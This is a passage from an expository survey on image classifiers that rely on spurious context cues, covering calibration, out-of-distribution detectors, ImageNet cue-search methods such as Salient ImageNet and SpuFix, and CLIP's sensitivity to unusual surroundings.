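### Memorising the exceptions

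Large networks can memorise many more exceptions than small ones. For *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces in which blond hair is rare among men. They gave rare combinations, such as blond men, more weight in training and measured each model's error on the combination it did worst on. On CelebA, this error was 25.6 percent for the smallest network and over 60 percent for large ones. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6 percent for a model too small to fit all the training pictures and at least 42.4 percent for models that fitted them all. The larger models had lower average error on both collections.

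One explanation is that large models tend towards the solution that requires the least memorising. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 50 of 1,000 training pictures have an unusual background and that the object is unclear in 100. A model that uses the background has to memorise 50 pictures, compared with 100 for one that uses the object. In artificial data, large models had a higher error rate than small ones on exceptions only when exceptions were rare and the spurious cue was clearer than the object cue. When all combinations of the two cues were equally common, large models did better than small ones.

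The finding is narrower than the title suggests, because it depends on the extra weight for rare combinations. Without it, models of every size did badly on the exceptions. Size therefore can't explain the reliance of ordinary classifiers, although it does help explain why some corrections fail on large networks. (Training methods that use such groups come later.)

### A confidence that was right in training

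A classifier can learn a probability that is correct for its training pictures and then apply it to other pictures for which it is wrong. Suppose 200 training pictures show a bird feeder and 195 of them have the label "hummingbird". If the classifier responds only to the feeder, it minimises cross-entropy loss by giving "hummingbird" a probability of 195/200, or 97.5 percent, which makes it perfectly calibrated on such pictures.

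Now suppose someone points a camera at a garden feeder, and a hummingbird is present in 5 percent of the frames. The classifier still reports a hummingbird with 97.5 percent confidence in every frame, and it is wrong in 95 percent of them. The odds of a bird given a feeder were 39 to 1 in training and are 1 to 19 at the camera, a difference by a factor of 741. The pixels of an empty feeder give the classifier no sign that the odds have changed. Adjusting its confidence on held-out pictures from the original collection wouldn't help either, since on those pictures the confidence is already correct. (Researchers who later searched ImageNet for such cues found real feeder pictures to test.)

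Calibration therefore depends on both the classifier and the source of the pictures. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) notes that overconfidence can also become more visible when images are corrupted. Context can change without any corruption, so the picture of the empty feeder may be perfectly sharp.

These errors are also hard to find by looking for doubtful predictions. Active learning saves labelling work by having people label only the pictures a model is least certain about. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that this fails when the model has learned a spurious correlation, because its uncertainty reflects the same correlation. Active learning would leave out the pictures of empty feeders, which the model most needs to train on.

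### High confidence from the feeder alone

A second illustration uses logits. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes, and a feeder adds 10 to the "hummingbird" logit while leaving the other 999 at 0. Without any bird in the picture, the softmax gives

$$p(\text{hummingbird}) = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 0.957$$

Suppose also that a visible hummingbird adds 12 to the hummingbird score. A bird without a feeder then gets a probability of 99.4 percent, and a bird at a feeder gets even more. Every test picture of a hummingbird contains the bird, so the classifier gets them all right, and its test accuracy doesn't show what it would do with an empty feeder.

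The softmax also turns moderate differences between cues into large differences in confidence. If the other 999 classes have logits of 0, a cue that raises a class's logit to 5 gives that class 13 percent confidence. A logit of 6.9 gives 50 percent, and a logit of 10 gives 96 percent. Logits tend to grow during training because larger weights further reduce the cross-entropy loss on pictures the classifier already gets right. Doubling all the logits in the example would leave the classifier's choices unchanged but raise its confidence that the empty feeder is a hummingbird to more than 99.99 percent.

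The confidence also depends on which other classes the classifier has. Suppose it had a "bird feeder" class, and a feeder added 12 to that class's logit. The empty feeder would then get 88 percent for "bird feeder" and 12 percent for "hummingbird", although the feeder would still add 10 to the hummingbird logit. Without that class or a "none of these" class, the classifier has to assign all the probability to objects that aren't there. Every ImageNet training picture is supposed to contain an object from the list, so training rarely penalises a confident answer to an empty feeder.

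Classifiers trained on COCO do get such corrections, because thousands of training pictures show a person without a tennis racket. This may be why Plumb and colleagues' classifier often missed rackets when no person was in the picture but seldom reported a racket that wasn't there.

A network can be confident even when the cues in an image disagree. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the vehicles in their digit-and-vehicle images, the logits stayed essentially the same, so the networks were just as confident when the vehicle contradicted the digit. Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits from their coloured test images. The ordinary network was wrong on more than 90 percent of the blank coloured images, and its measured uncertainty was zero.

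### Detectors for unfamiliar pictures

One safeguard is an out-of-distribution detector, a program that rejects pictures containing none of the known classes. It computes a score for each picture, often from the classifier's confidence or logits, and accepts the picture if the score is above a threshold. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 percent of pictures that contain a known class, then measure how many pictures without one it wrongly accepts.

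*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) tested detectors on a ResNet-18 trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. One group of foreign pictures showed land or water without birds, and the other showed unrelated things, such as house numbers and indoor scenes. The table gives the percentage of foreign pictures that each detector accepted when 70 percent of the training birds had their usual background.

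| Detector's score | Unrelated pictures | Land or water without birds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Energy, computed from the logits | 37.4 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis, distance from the typical features of each class | 0.8 | 69.4 |
| Gram, computed from matrices of features | 0.7 | 58.3 |

The two feature-based detectors rejected almost all the unrelated pictures but accepted most of the birdless landscapes. On average, the classifier called 93.9 percent of the water scenes waterbirds and 80.7 percent of the land scenes landbirds. Most of these context-only errors also passed the detector.

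Ming and colleagues also conclude that detection gets much worse as the background becomes more predictive in training, but the evidence for this is weaker. With the energy score, the detector accepted 59.9 percent of birdless scenes when the background was unrelated to the type of bird, 74.2 percent at a 70 percent match and 74.4 percent at a 90 percent match. Each setting had only four training runs, and results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 12 points. The 59.9 percent figure also means that a detector can accept most birdless scenes even when the background doesn't predict the label, perhaps simply because the scenes resemble the training pictures.

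They also proved that context can produce any level of confidence. In their model, let $u$ be the strength of the context cue and $\beta$ a positive constant that sets how much the classifier uses it. If the two classes are equally common and the picture contains nothing relevant to either, the probability of the first class is

$$p = \sigma(2\beta u)$$

For $\beta = 1$, a cue of strength 2.3 gives 99 percent confidence, and a stronger cue gives higher confidence. No detector that uses only this confidence can distinguish such a picture from an ordinary one. The theorem assumes that the classifier already uses context and that the cue can be as strong as necessary, so it doesn't show how often this effect occurs in real photographs.

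## Searching ImageNet for cues that trigger a class alone, 2021 to 2026

Ming and colleagues knew which cue to test because Waterbirds was designed to contain it. The cues in ImageNet's 1,000 classes were unplanned, and people found examples such as the arm holding a dumbbell and the players with a rugby ball one at a time, usually by looking closely at a few pictures. From 2021, several groups tried to search the whole collection. They found hundreds of cues, but most of their tests measured how much a cue helps when the object is also in the picture. Neuhaus and colleagues went further and collected thousands of real photographs that show a cue without its object.

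### The smallest set of pixels that suffices

One way to find out what a classifier relies on is to remove everything it can do without. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for a minimal set of pixels $S$ that keeps the prediction confident:

$$p_k(x_S) \ge \tau$$

Here $x_S$ is the picture with every pixel outside $S$ set to an average value, and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.99.

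There are too many possible sets of pixels to try them all, so the program masks pixels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose loss lowers the confidence least, until none are left. It then keeps just enough of the pixels it masked last to reach the threshold. This would take more than a billion runs of the network for one ImageNet picture, so Carter and colleagues used a faster search for ImageNet, which masks many pixels at once in an order based on how strongly each affects the confidence. The sets it finds always reach the threshold, but they may be larger than necessary.

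On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, standard networks needed on average less than 5 percent of the pixels to reach 99 percent confidence. On ImageNet, an Inception network needed about 9 percent of the pixels to reach 90 percent confidence. Four volunteers who saw only the top 5 percent of the CIFAR-10 pixels named just 19.2 percent of the objects correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

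This fault is related to reliance on context but distinct from it. People can recognise a bird feeder, and a picture of one can mislead networks of quite different designs, whereas the pixel sets mean nothing to people and mostly work only on the network they came from. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5 percent sets with 94.8 percent accuracy, while a second ResNet-18, trained the same way from a different random start, reached 25.8 percent on them. The masked pictures are also unlike anything a camera produces, while a picture of an empty feeder is an ordinary photograph.

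Carter and colleagues argue that the sets are real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on 5 percent sets were about as accurate as networks trained on whole pictures (92.5 percent for one design). But the pixels were chosen to support the answer of a network that had seen the whole picture, so the selection itself may reveal that answer. Random 5 percent sets cannot reveal it this way, and networks trained on those reached 50.3 percent accuracy.

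Some of the ImageNet pixel sets look like context. The set for a pizza lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and the set for a giant panda included bamboo. The sets also clustered near the borders of the pictures, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign of heavy reliance on backgrounds. But the faster search also tended to select border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the slower search had found different sets that worked equally well. The clustering may therefore come partly from the search method.

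### Features labelled by people

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined a network's features instead of single pixels. They used an adversarially robust ResNet-50, which learns from pictures that a program keeps altering slightly to make the network misclassify them. Such networks are less accurate than ordinary ones, but their features more often correspond to something a person can name.

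For each class $k$, Singla and Feizi ranked the features by their average contribution to the logit:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar{\phi}_j$$

where $\bar{\phi}_j$ is the average value of feature $j$ over the training pictures that the network assigns to the class. They showed the top five features to crowd workers. For each feature, the workers saw the five pictures with the highest values, heat maps of those pictures, and copies that a program had changed to raise the feature further. These copies helped when a heat map was ambiguous. One map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the changed picture made clear that the feature responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each feature showed the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose a separate object or the background, the feature counted as spurious.

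In the first 232 classes, the workers marked 160 of 1,160 features as spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the work to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious features out of 5,000, spread over 357 classes. A feature can be part of the object for one class and context for another. For example, one that seems to respond to mountains was spurious for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but not for "valley" or "volcano".

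To test other classifiers, Singla and Feizi added noise to the region that a feature highlights and measured the loss of accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4 percent of the pictures labelled "drake", a male duck. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the duck lowered it by at most 4.6. Over all the classes tested, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on the context as from noise on the object.

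These results are good evidence that the networks use context to recognise objects. But Neuhaus and colleagues object that the duck is still in every picture, so the test cannot show whether water alone would produce the answer "drake". When Singla, Moayeri and Feizi compared 42 networks, they found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to spurious features. Searching with a robust network may therefore turn up cues that matter less to ordinary ones.

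### Fifteen classes with strong cues

In 15 of the 1,000 classes, the workers marked all five features as spurious. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi studied these classes separately in *Hard ImageNet* (2022). The classes include skis, sunglasses, swimming caps, volleyballs, hockey pucks, balance beams, howler monkeys and the space bar of a keyboard. Workers outlined the object in 19,097 training pictures and 750 validation pictures.

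The outlines showed that most of these objects are small and far from the centre. The standard test procedure crops each picture to its middle, which sometimes removes the object entirely. Strong reliance on context is expected here, since Fatima and colleagues also found that backgrounds matter most when objects are small.

Moayeri and colleagues then removed the objects in three ways: greying out the object, greying out the whole box around it, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the picture. With each method, a small vision transformer choosing among all 1,000 classes still gave the original label to more than half of the pictures. It did so several times less often for 20 more typical ImageNet classes. Bersch and colleagues' models also named removed objects far less often, so these 15 classes are extreme cases. As with the rugby ball, the label may be the closest one available,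 because ImageNet has no "skier" or "gymnast".

Moayeri and colleagues also trained a new last layer that chose among only the 15 classes. Its accuracy was 96.8 percent on intact pictures and 81.2 percent when a piece of background covered the object's box. The second figure overstates the problem, because "puck" is a sensible guess for an ice rink when the alternatives are things like sunglasses and howler monkeys. Combining two methods of retraining the last layer to rely less on context lowered accuracy on the covered pictures only to 77.8 percent.

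### Sorting pictures by the strength of their cues

The labelled features can also sort ordinary photographs. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, gave each picture a score for how strongly it shows the spurious cues of its class. If $J_k$ is the set of features that workers marked as spurious for class $k$, the score is

$$s_k(x) = \frac{1}{|J_k|}\sum_{j \in J_k}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

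where $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ are the mean and standard deviation of feature $j$ within the class. Otters in water get high scores, and otters on land get low ones. The spurious gap of a class is a classifier's accuracy on the ten validation pictures with the highest scores minus its accuracy on the ten with the lowest.

All 89 classifiers did worse on the low-scoring pictures, by 10 to 30 percent on average over the 357 classes. These gaps in performance varied about three times as much between classes as between classifiers, and the classifiers tended to have large gaps in the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69. Wang and colleagues conclude that the training data influence how much classifiers rely on such cues far more than the training method does.

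That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates it. Every classifier saw the same 20 pictures per class, so a single badly lit picture of an otter on land would lower all their scores for otters. This raises the variation between classes and the correlation between classifiers. Pictures without the usual cue may also be harder for other reasons, such as an unusual angle. Singh and colleagues had already noticed this problem with skateboards.

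In 15.7 percent of the classes the gap was negative, meaning that classifiers did better without the cue. The most striking case is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2 percent lower on pictures that prominently show the body of a car, presumably because the classifiers named the car instead. Such competition between classes is common, since 63.8 percent of the spurious features were part of the object for some other class. It is often a labelling problem. In the five classes with the most negative gaps, Beyer and colleagues' corrected labels list several objects in 80 percent of the high-scoring pictures and only 8 percent of the low-scoring ones.

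Wang and colleagues also retrained the last layer of five networks on the 100 lowest-scoring training pictures of each class. This reduced the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points but lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points.

### Splitting a class into components

Ranking features by their average contribution can miss a cue that appears in only some of the pictures. Neuhaus and colleagues found a feeder in about 15 percent of the hummingbird training pictures and part of one in another 15 percent. Such a cue adds little to the average, but it makes the pictures that contain it differ from the rest, so the researchers looked for the main differences between pictures of the same class.

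Their method starts from the separate terms of the logit, $\psi_k(x)_j = w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j$. It then applies principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. Each direction $v_l$ combines many features, and its contribution to the logit is

$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar{\psi}_k,\; v_l \big\rangle$$

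where $\bar{\psi}_k$ is the average of $\psi_k$ over the training pictures of the class and the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The logit then splits exactly into these contributions:

$$f_k(x) = c_k + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

The constant $c_k$ is the average logit of the class's own training pictures. A component with a positive $\alpha_l$ raises the logit above this average, and one with a negative $\alpha_l$ lowers the logit.

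To find out which components represent harmful cues, Neuhaus and colleagues did the following for every class:

1. They took the 128 components that vary most and generated a picture for each. The program started from plain grey and changed the pixels, within a fixed budget, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. This requires a robust network, because with an ordinary one the result looks like noise.
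2. They kept the ten components whose generated pictures the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence.
3. A researcher looked at each generated picture, the five training pictures with the highest $\alpha_l$, and heat maps for all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the object.

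For one hummingbird component, the program started from a grey image and produced a feeder with no bird, which the network classified as a hummingbird with a confidence of 1.00. This is a stricter test than amplifying a feature in an existing photograph, because the grey image contained no feeder.

The check took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The researcher marked 337 components, and a second person rejected 15, which left 322 in 230 classes. This is fewer than the 630 features that Singla, Moayeri and Feizi report, mainly because Neuhaus and colleagues used stricter criteria. The two methods also find different things. When Neuhaus and colleagues applied their analysis to the robust network from the earlier work, the top five components for "hummingbird" separated distinct groups of pictures, while the network's top five features all picked out similar pictures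 and missed the feeder.

### Photographs of the cue without the object

Generated pictures are artificial, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$ and searched the top results for ones that show the cue but not the object. OpenImages has few pictures of hummingbird feeders, and many of its top results for the hummingbird class showed red flowers, so they added feeder photographs from Flickr.

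For four classes, they show ten such photographs that the robust network and three ordinary networks all labelled as the absent object. The robust network's confidence ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for "hummingbird" on feeders and from 0.79 to 0.97 for "freight car" on graffiti. It was lower for "fireboat" on water jets (0.53 to 0.84) and for "koala" on eucalyptus and other plants (0.36 to 0.74). Two of the feeder pictures show bees, and the networks labelled them "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

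The full test set, called Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. For a photograph to be included, two people had to agree that it shows the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to predict the object. A classifier's score is its AUC for telling each class's cue photographs from ordinary test pictures of that class, averaged over the 100 classes. The table gives this score and the ImageNet accuracy for some of the classifiers, before and after SpuFix, the correction described below. ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes.

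| Classifier | Training data | Accuracy (%) | Mean AUC | Accuracy with SpuFix (%) | Mean AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4 | 0.630 | 56.8 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8 | 0.803 | 84.8 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1 | 0.850 | 81.1 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1 | 0.882 | 87.1 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0 | 0.910 | 87.0 | 0.913 |
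| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0 | 0.917 | 85.9 | 0.925 |
| BEiT-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6 | 0.921 | 88.6 | 0.927 |

An AUC of 0.630 means that in 37 percent of random pairs, the photograph without the object gets a higher score for the class than the photograph with it. The other classifiers do better, and those pretrained on ImageNet-21k do best, partly because that dataset has classes for some of the cues. But classes such as "flagpole", whose cue is an American flag, and "bookshop", whose cue is a storefront, remain difficult for them.

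These scores do not measure how often classifiers err in ordinary use, because a photograph entered the test set only if it had already misled at least two of four networks. The set would be the same whether 75 out of 80 feeder photographs misled them or 75 out of 8,000. AUC does not count errors either. A classifier that gave every feeder a 0.90 probability of being a hummingbird and every real hummingbird 0.95 would have a perfect AUC of 1 but be wrong about every feeder.

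The selection also makes it harder to compare classifiers. The photographs were selected using four networks: the robust ResNet-50, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B. Because the set consists of pictures that misled these networks, it will tend to make them look worse than others. It may also do this to similar networks, which could be one reason why ConvNeXt-L, a larger version of ConvNeXt-B, has a lower AUC than the less accurate ViT-B when both train on ImageNet alone.

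The set does show that these errors occur on thousands of unedited photographs and that networks of very different designs share them. Earlier evidence, which came from edited pictures or a handful of examples, had not shown this.

### Cutting out the cue's contribution

Because the logit is a sum of components, a programmer can remove a spurious one without retraining the network. SpuFix, the correction that Neuhaus and colleagues propose, subtracts the positive part of every component that people marked as spurious:

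$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in S_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\}$$

where $S_k$ is the set of spurious components of class $k$. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an empty feeder has a hummingbird logit of 9, of which the feeder component contributes 6, and that the next-best class has a logit of 5. SpuFix lowers the hummingbird logit to 3, and the classifier chooses the other class.

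To apply the correction to another network without further labelling, the program finds the direction in that network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the training pictures of the class. It then removes the positive part along that direction.

The robust ResNet-50 gained most, with its mean AUC rising from 0.630 to 0.763. Its accuracy fell by 0.6 points, but some of the lost correct answers had relied on cues other than the object. In test pictures labelled "puck" or "balance beam", for example, the crop often leaves the object out. Other networks gained much less, at most 0.025 in the table.

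Part of the large gain may be circular, because the researchers selected the photographs using the same component that SpuFix cuts. To check this, they gathered 30 pictures without using any network: ten feeders without hummingbirds, ten canal scenes without gondolas and ten American flags without flagpoles. The robust network named the absent object in 21 of them before the correction and in 7 afterwards. The sample is small and the network is weak, but these figures are closer to a real error rate than any in the table.

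SpuFix corrects only errors in which context alone triggers a class. It leaves negative contributions unchanged, so a hummingbird photographed away from a feeder still gets a lower logit.

### Objects as unplanned triggers

Security researchers study a similar problem called backdoors. A backdoor is a pattern that makes a classifier give a particular answer, and usually an attacker has planted it in the training data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a way to find everyday objects that already appear alongside many others in ImageNet and similar collections. These objects could serve as triggers if somebody changed the labels, with no need to add anything to the photographs. The work shows how many suitable objects such collections contain. Because the labels have to be changed, it does not show that ordinary classifiers misread these objects.

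In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) found 315 unplanned triggers in 56 ordinary classifiers from the internet. However, their search followed 20 known types of planted trigger and was not limited to companion objects.

### Newer searches, 2024 to 2026

Neuhaus and colleagues needed a person to inspect every class, and a large collection of photographs to test the result. Most later methods try to replace the person, the photographs, or both. In *Clarify* (2024), people describe a model's mistakes in ordinary words. They found 31 misconceptions in ImageNet this way, and a standard model did worse on pictures that lacked the described feature. Some of the 31 don't concern surroundings. For example, the feature for "cup" was a tea cup.

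*Diffexplainer* (2024) uses an image generator to visualise features and compares the results with the human labels of Salient ImageNet. *Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) uses one to produce pictures of a cue instead of filtering photographs for it.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, search for cues by name. They use CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and words into lists of numbers that can be compared. The weights of each class start as the list for the class name and then change as the last layer trains on ImageNet. A program collects words from automatic captions of the training pictures and removes those related to any class. It scores each remaining word $c$, with list $M(c)$, by how much closer it is to the trained weights of class $k$ than to those of the class it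 matches least:

$$s_{k}(c) = w_k \cdot M(c) - \min_{k'}\, w_{k'} \cdot M(c)$$

A high score for "firemen" under "fire truck" suggests that the classifier uses firemen as a cue for fire trucks, even if no test picture shows firemen without a truck. To check this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of firemen with a peafowl. The classifier recognised the peafowl in every picture in the first set, but it labelled only 5.3 percent of the second set "peafowl" and 93.4 percent "fire truck".

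The size of this effect is uncertain because image generators also learn from ordinary photographs. A generator prompted for firemen may add a fire engine in the background, which would make "fire truck" a correct answer. Spurious ImageNet avoids this problem because two people checked each photograph. *SpurLens* (2025) uses a language model to propose 32 possible cues for each of that set's 100 classes, to test models that answer questions about pictures.

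Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look inside vision transformers by training a second network to reproduce a transformer's calculations with only a few concepts active at a time. They read from the second network's weights how strongly one concept influences another, then multiply this by how often the two are active together. When they neutralised the ten most important concepts for a class, CLIP's accuracy on 50 classes fell from 60 to 22 percent, while neutralising random concepts did not lower it. This confirms that the concepts matter to the prediction, but it does not show which of them belong to the object and which to its surroundings.

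Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use the boxes around ImageNet's objects to make that distinction. A vision transformer can process a picture with one of its 196 patches left out, so the patch doesn't have to be covered with a grey square that could mislead the model. The influence of a patch is the drop in the model's confidence when that patch is missing. Kang and colleagues divide the largest influence outside the box by the largest inside it. A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box.

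They compared three transformers of the same design on 26,317 pictures that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 after ordinary training with labels and 0.68 for a model that had first learned to fill in missing parts of pictures. It was 0.35 for DINO, which had first learned without labels by matching different views of the same picture. The training method therefore affects this measure more than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. However, removing one patch at a time probably underestimates the effect of large backgrounds, because if a lawn covers 80 patches, the other 79 are still visible.

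"Space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest ratios for every model. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred pictures with high ratios and found that many of the objects were tiny or appeared with people who drew the model's attention. They also found boxes that were wrong or incomplete. It can be hard to say what counts as context. For example, the box for the space bar, which has the highest ratio under ordinary training, leaves out the other keys, and ImageNet has nearly identical pictures labelled "typewriter keyboard".

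## Large-scale pretraining and vision-language models, 2021 to 2026

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from ImageNet or COCO, which have a fixed list of classes and at most about 1.3 million training pictures. Since 2021, many of the strongest vision models have learned from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures, mostly from the web and often with captions. Tests up to November 2026 found that these models still lose accuracy when an object appears in unusual surroundings, and that more data alone has not reduced the loss. Collections of this size include keyboards in shop windows and skis in garages, so the models should rely on surroundings much less if that reliance comes from narrow data.

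### CLIP and the case for more data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures with captions. It consists of two networks. One turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $z(x)$, and the other turns a piece of text into a list $t$ of the same length. The similarity of picture and text is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

$$s(x,t) = \frac{z(x)\cdot t}{\|z(x)\|\,\|t\|}$$

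During training, a program takes a large batch of pictures and captions. It adjusts both networks so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the other captions in the batch.

CLIP can then classify pictures without any training on the classes, which is known as zero-shot classification. A user writes a sentence for every class, such as "a photo of a hummingbird", and the text network turns the sentences into lists $t_1, t_2, \dots$ A softmax over the similarities gives the probabilities:

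$$p_k(x) = \frac{\exp(s(x,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s(x,t_j)/\tau)}$$

Because the constant $\tau$ is small, a slight difference in similarity is enough to produce high confidence. With $\tau = 0.01$, similarities of 0.24 and 0.21 become logits of 24 and 21, which makes the first class 20 times as probable as the second.

There are good reasons to expect a model trained on captioned web images, such as CLIP, to rely less on context. Nagarajan and colleagues' theory suggests that more training images of objects outside their usual surroundings would help, and Beery and colleagues' camera-trap results suggest the same of images from more places. The web supplies both. Captions also name things that ImageNet's labels leave out. A photograph of an empty feeder may have the caption "our new bird feeder", which gives CLIP a name for the feeder. A user worried that CLIP will label empty feeders as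 hummingbirds can type in "a photo of an empty bird feeder" as an extra class. On Neuhaus and colleagues' photographs that show a cue without its object, the classifiers pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k did best.

Training on more web images may not make classifiers rely less on surroundings, because people take much the same pictures for the web as for any other collection. They usually photograph skis with a skier on them, so a dataset five times larger will contain about five times as many pictures of skis alone, but their share will stay the same. CLIP's training task may even encourage the use of context. The model has to match each caption to the right picture in a batch of thousands of unrelated ones. It can match "a hummingbird at our feeder" by recognising only the feeder, unless another picture in the batch also shows one.

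### CounterAnimal and the problem of sorting by accuracy

In 2024 Wang and others tested CLIP with CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal. Each kind appears in an easy set and a hard set, and the hard set is supposed to show the animals against unusual backgrounds. A mid-sized CLIP model misclassified 32.1 percent of the easy set and 46.6 percent of the hard one.

In *Concept Regions Matter* (November 2025), Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi object that the division into easy and hard is based on CLIP's own accuracy. Any collection sorted this way will show an accuracy gap, whether or not backgrounds contribute to it. The flamingos in the two sets, for example, also differ in pose.

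To find out what caused the errors, Agarwal and colleagues grouped the patches of each picture into clusters with similar features, so that a bird might form one cluster and the water around it another. They blocked CLIP's attention to one cluster at a time and measured how far the picture's similarity to the predicted class fell. This method doesn't require covering any part of the picture. They counted an error as background-driven if the influential clusters lay mainly on the background.

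Background-driven errors made up only 6.2 percent of CLIP's errors on the easy set and 7.3 percent on the hard set. In about 60 percent of all errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues call the two background shares nearly identical, but CLIP made more errors overall on the hard set, so it made background-driven errors on about 2.0 percent of all pictures in the easy set and 3.4 percent in the hard set. That difference accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the sets.

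However, the method can miss an important kind of error, in which CLIP fails because the animal's usual background is missing. If CLIP labels a polar bear on grass "brown bear", the influential region would probably be the bear, so the error would count as a confusion between similar animals, even if CLIP would have been right had the bear stood on snow. The small shares are evidence that backgrounds seldom trigger a wrong class by themselves on these pictures, but they are much weaker evidence about how often CLIP needs the usual background to get the animal right.

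Agarwal and colleagues also built a more controlled collection, COVAR. They took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object on 20 backgrounds, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the edited pictures than on the originals. It hardly fell in three classes but fell by more than 50 points in three others. These drops include any damage done by the editing itself, which Xiao and colleagues' background gap excludes.

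### Objects in typical and atypical company

*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported a broader test. It compared the same models on objects pictured with things they usually appear with and on objects of the same classes pictured with unusual ones. The images were COCO photographs with nothing cut out or pasted in.

They used NPMI, the score Zlotnikov and colleagues had used to match objects to places, to decide which objects usually appear together. They computed it for every pair of COCO's 80 classes from 117,266 training pictures. In a made-up example, 100 of 10,000 pictures show a toaster, 200 show a microwave and 50 show both. By chance, only 2 would show both, so the pair is 25 times as common as expected. The NPMI is the logarithm of 25 divided by minus the logarithm of 50/10,000, which is 3.22/5.30, or 0.61. If 1,000 pictures show a car and 2 of them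 also show a toaster, where chance predicts 10, the NPMI is −0.19.

For each target class, Gairola and colleagues labelled the 20% of companions with the highest NPMI as typical and the 20% with the lowest as atypical. A test picture entered the typical set if it showed the target with at least one typical companion and no atypical one, and the atypical set if the reverse was true. Typical pictures outnumbered atypical ones by about nine to one, so the researchers discarded most of the typical pictures to roughly balance the two sets within each class. That left 465 typical and 389 atypical pictures, covering 64 classes.

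The typicality gap is the model's score on the typical set minus its score on the atypical set. The table gives it in points. The score for one of the models is F1, which combines precision ($P$) and recall ($R$) as $2PR/(P+R)$.

| Model | What it learned from | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO detector, ResNet-50 | COCO | AP | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO detector, Swin-L (larger) | COCO | AP | 5.4 |
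| Co-DINO detector, Swin-L | Objects365, another labelled collection, then COCO | AP | 5.7 |
| Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any words | several collections | AP | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 with a new last layer | 1.7 billion pictures without labels, then COCO | F1 | 8.6 |
| CLIP | 400 million pictures with captions | mAP | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP | 2 billion pictures with captions | mAP | 11.0 |

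Gaps measured with different scores are not comparable. For one way of training DINOv3, Gairola and colleagues report a gap of about 4 points in F1 and about 9 in mAP on these pictures. Still, the two detectors with the larger network show that a model can halve a smaller related model's gap without eliminating it.

All these gaps are far smaller than the 42 points that Singh and colleagues found for objects such as skis and skateboards with and without the things that usually appear alongside them. This is partly because they had picked the 20 most affected classes, and partly because equal numbers of pictures remove the effect of rarity on AP.

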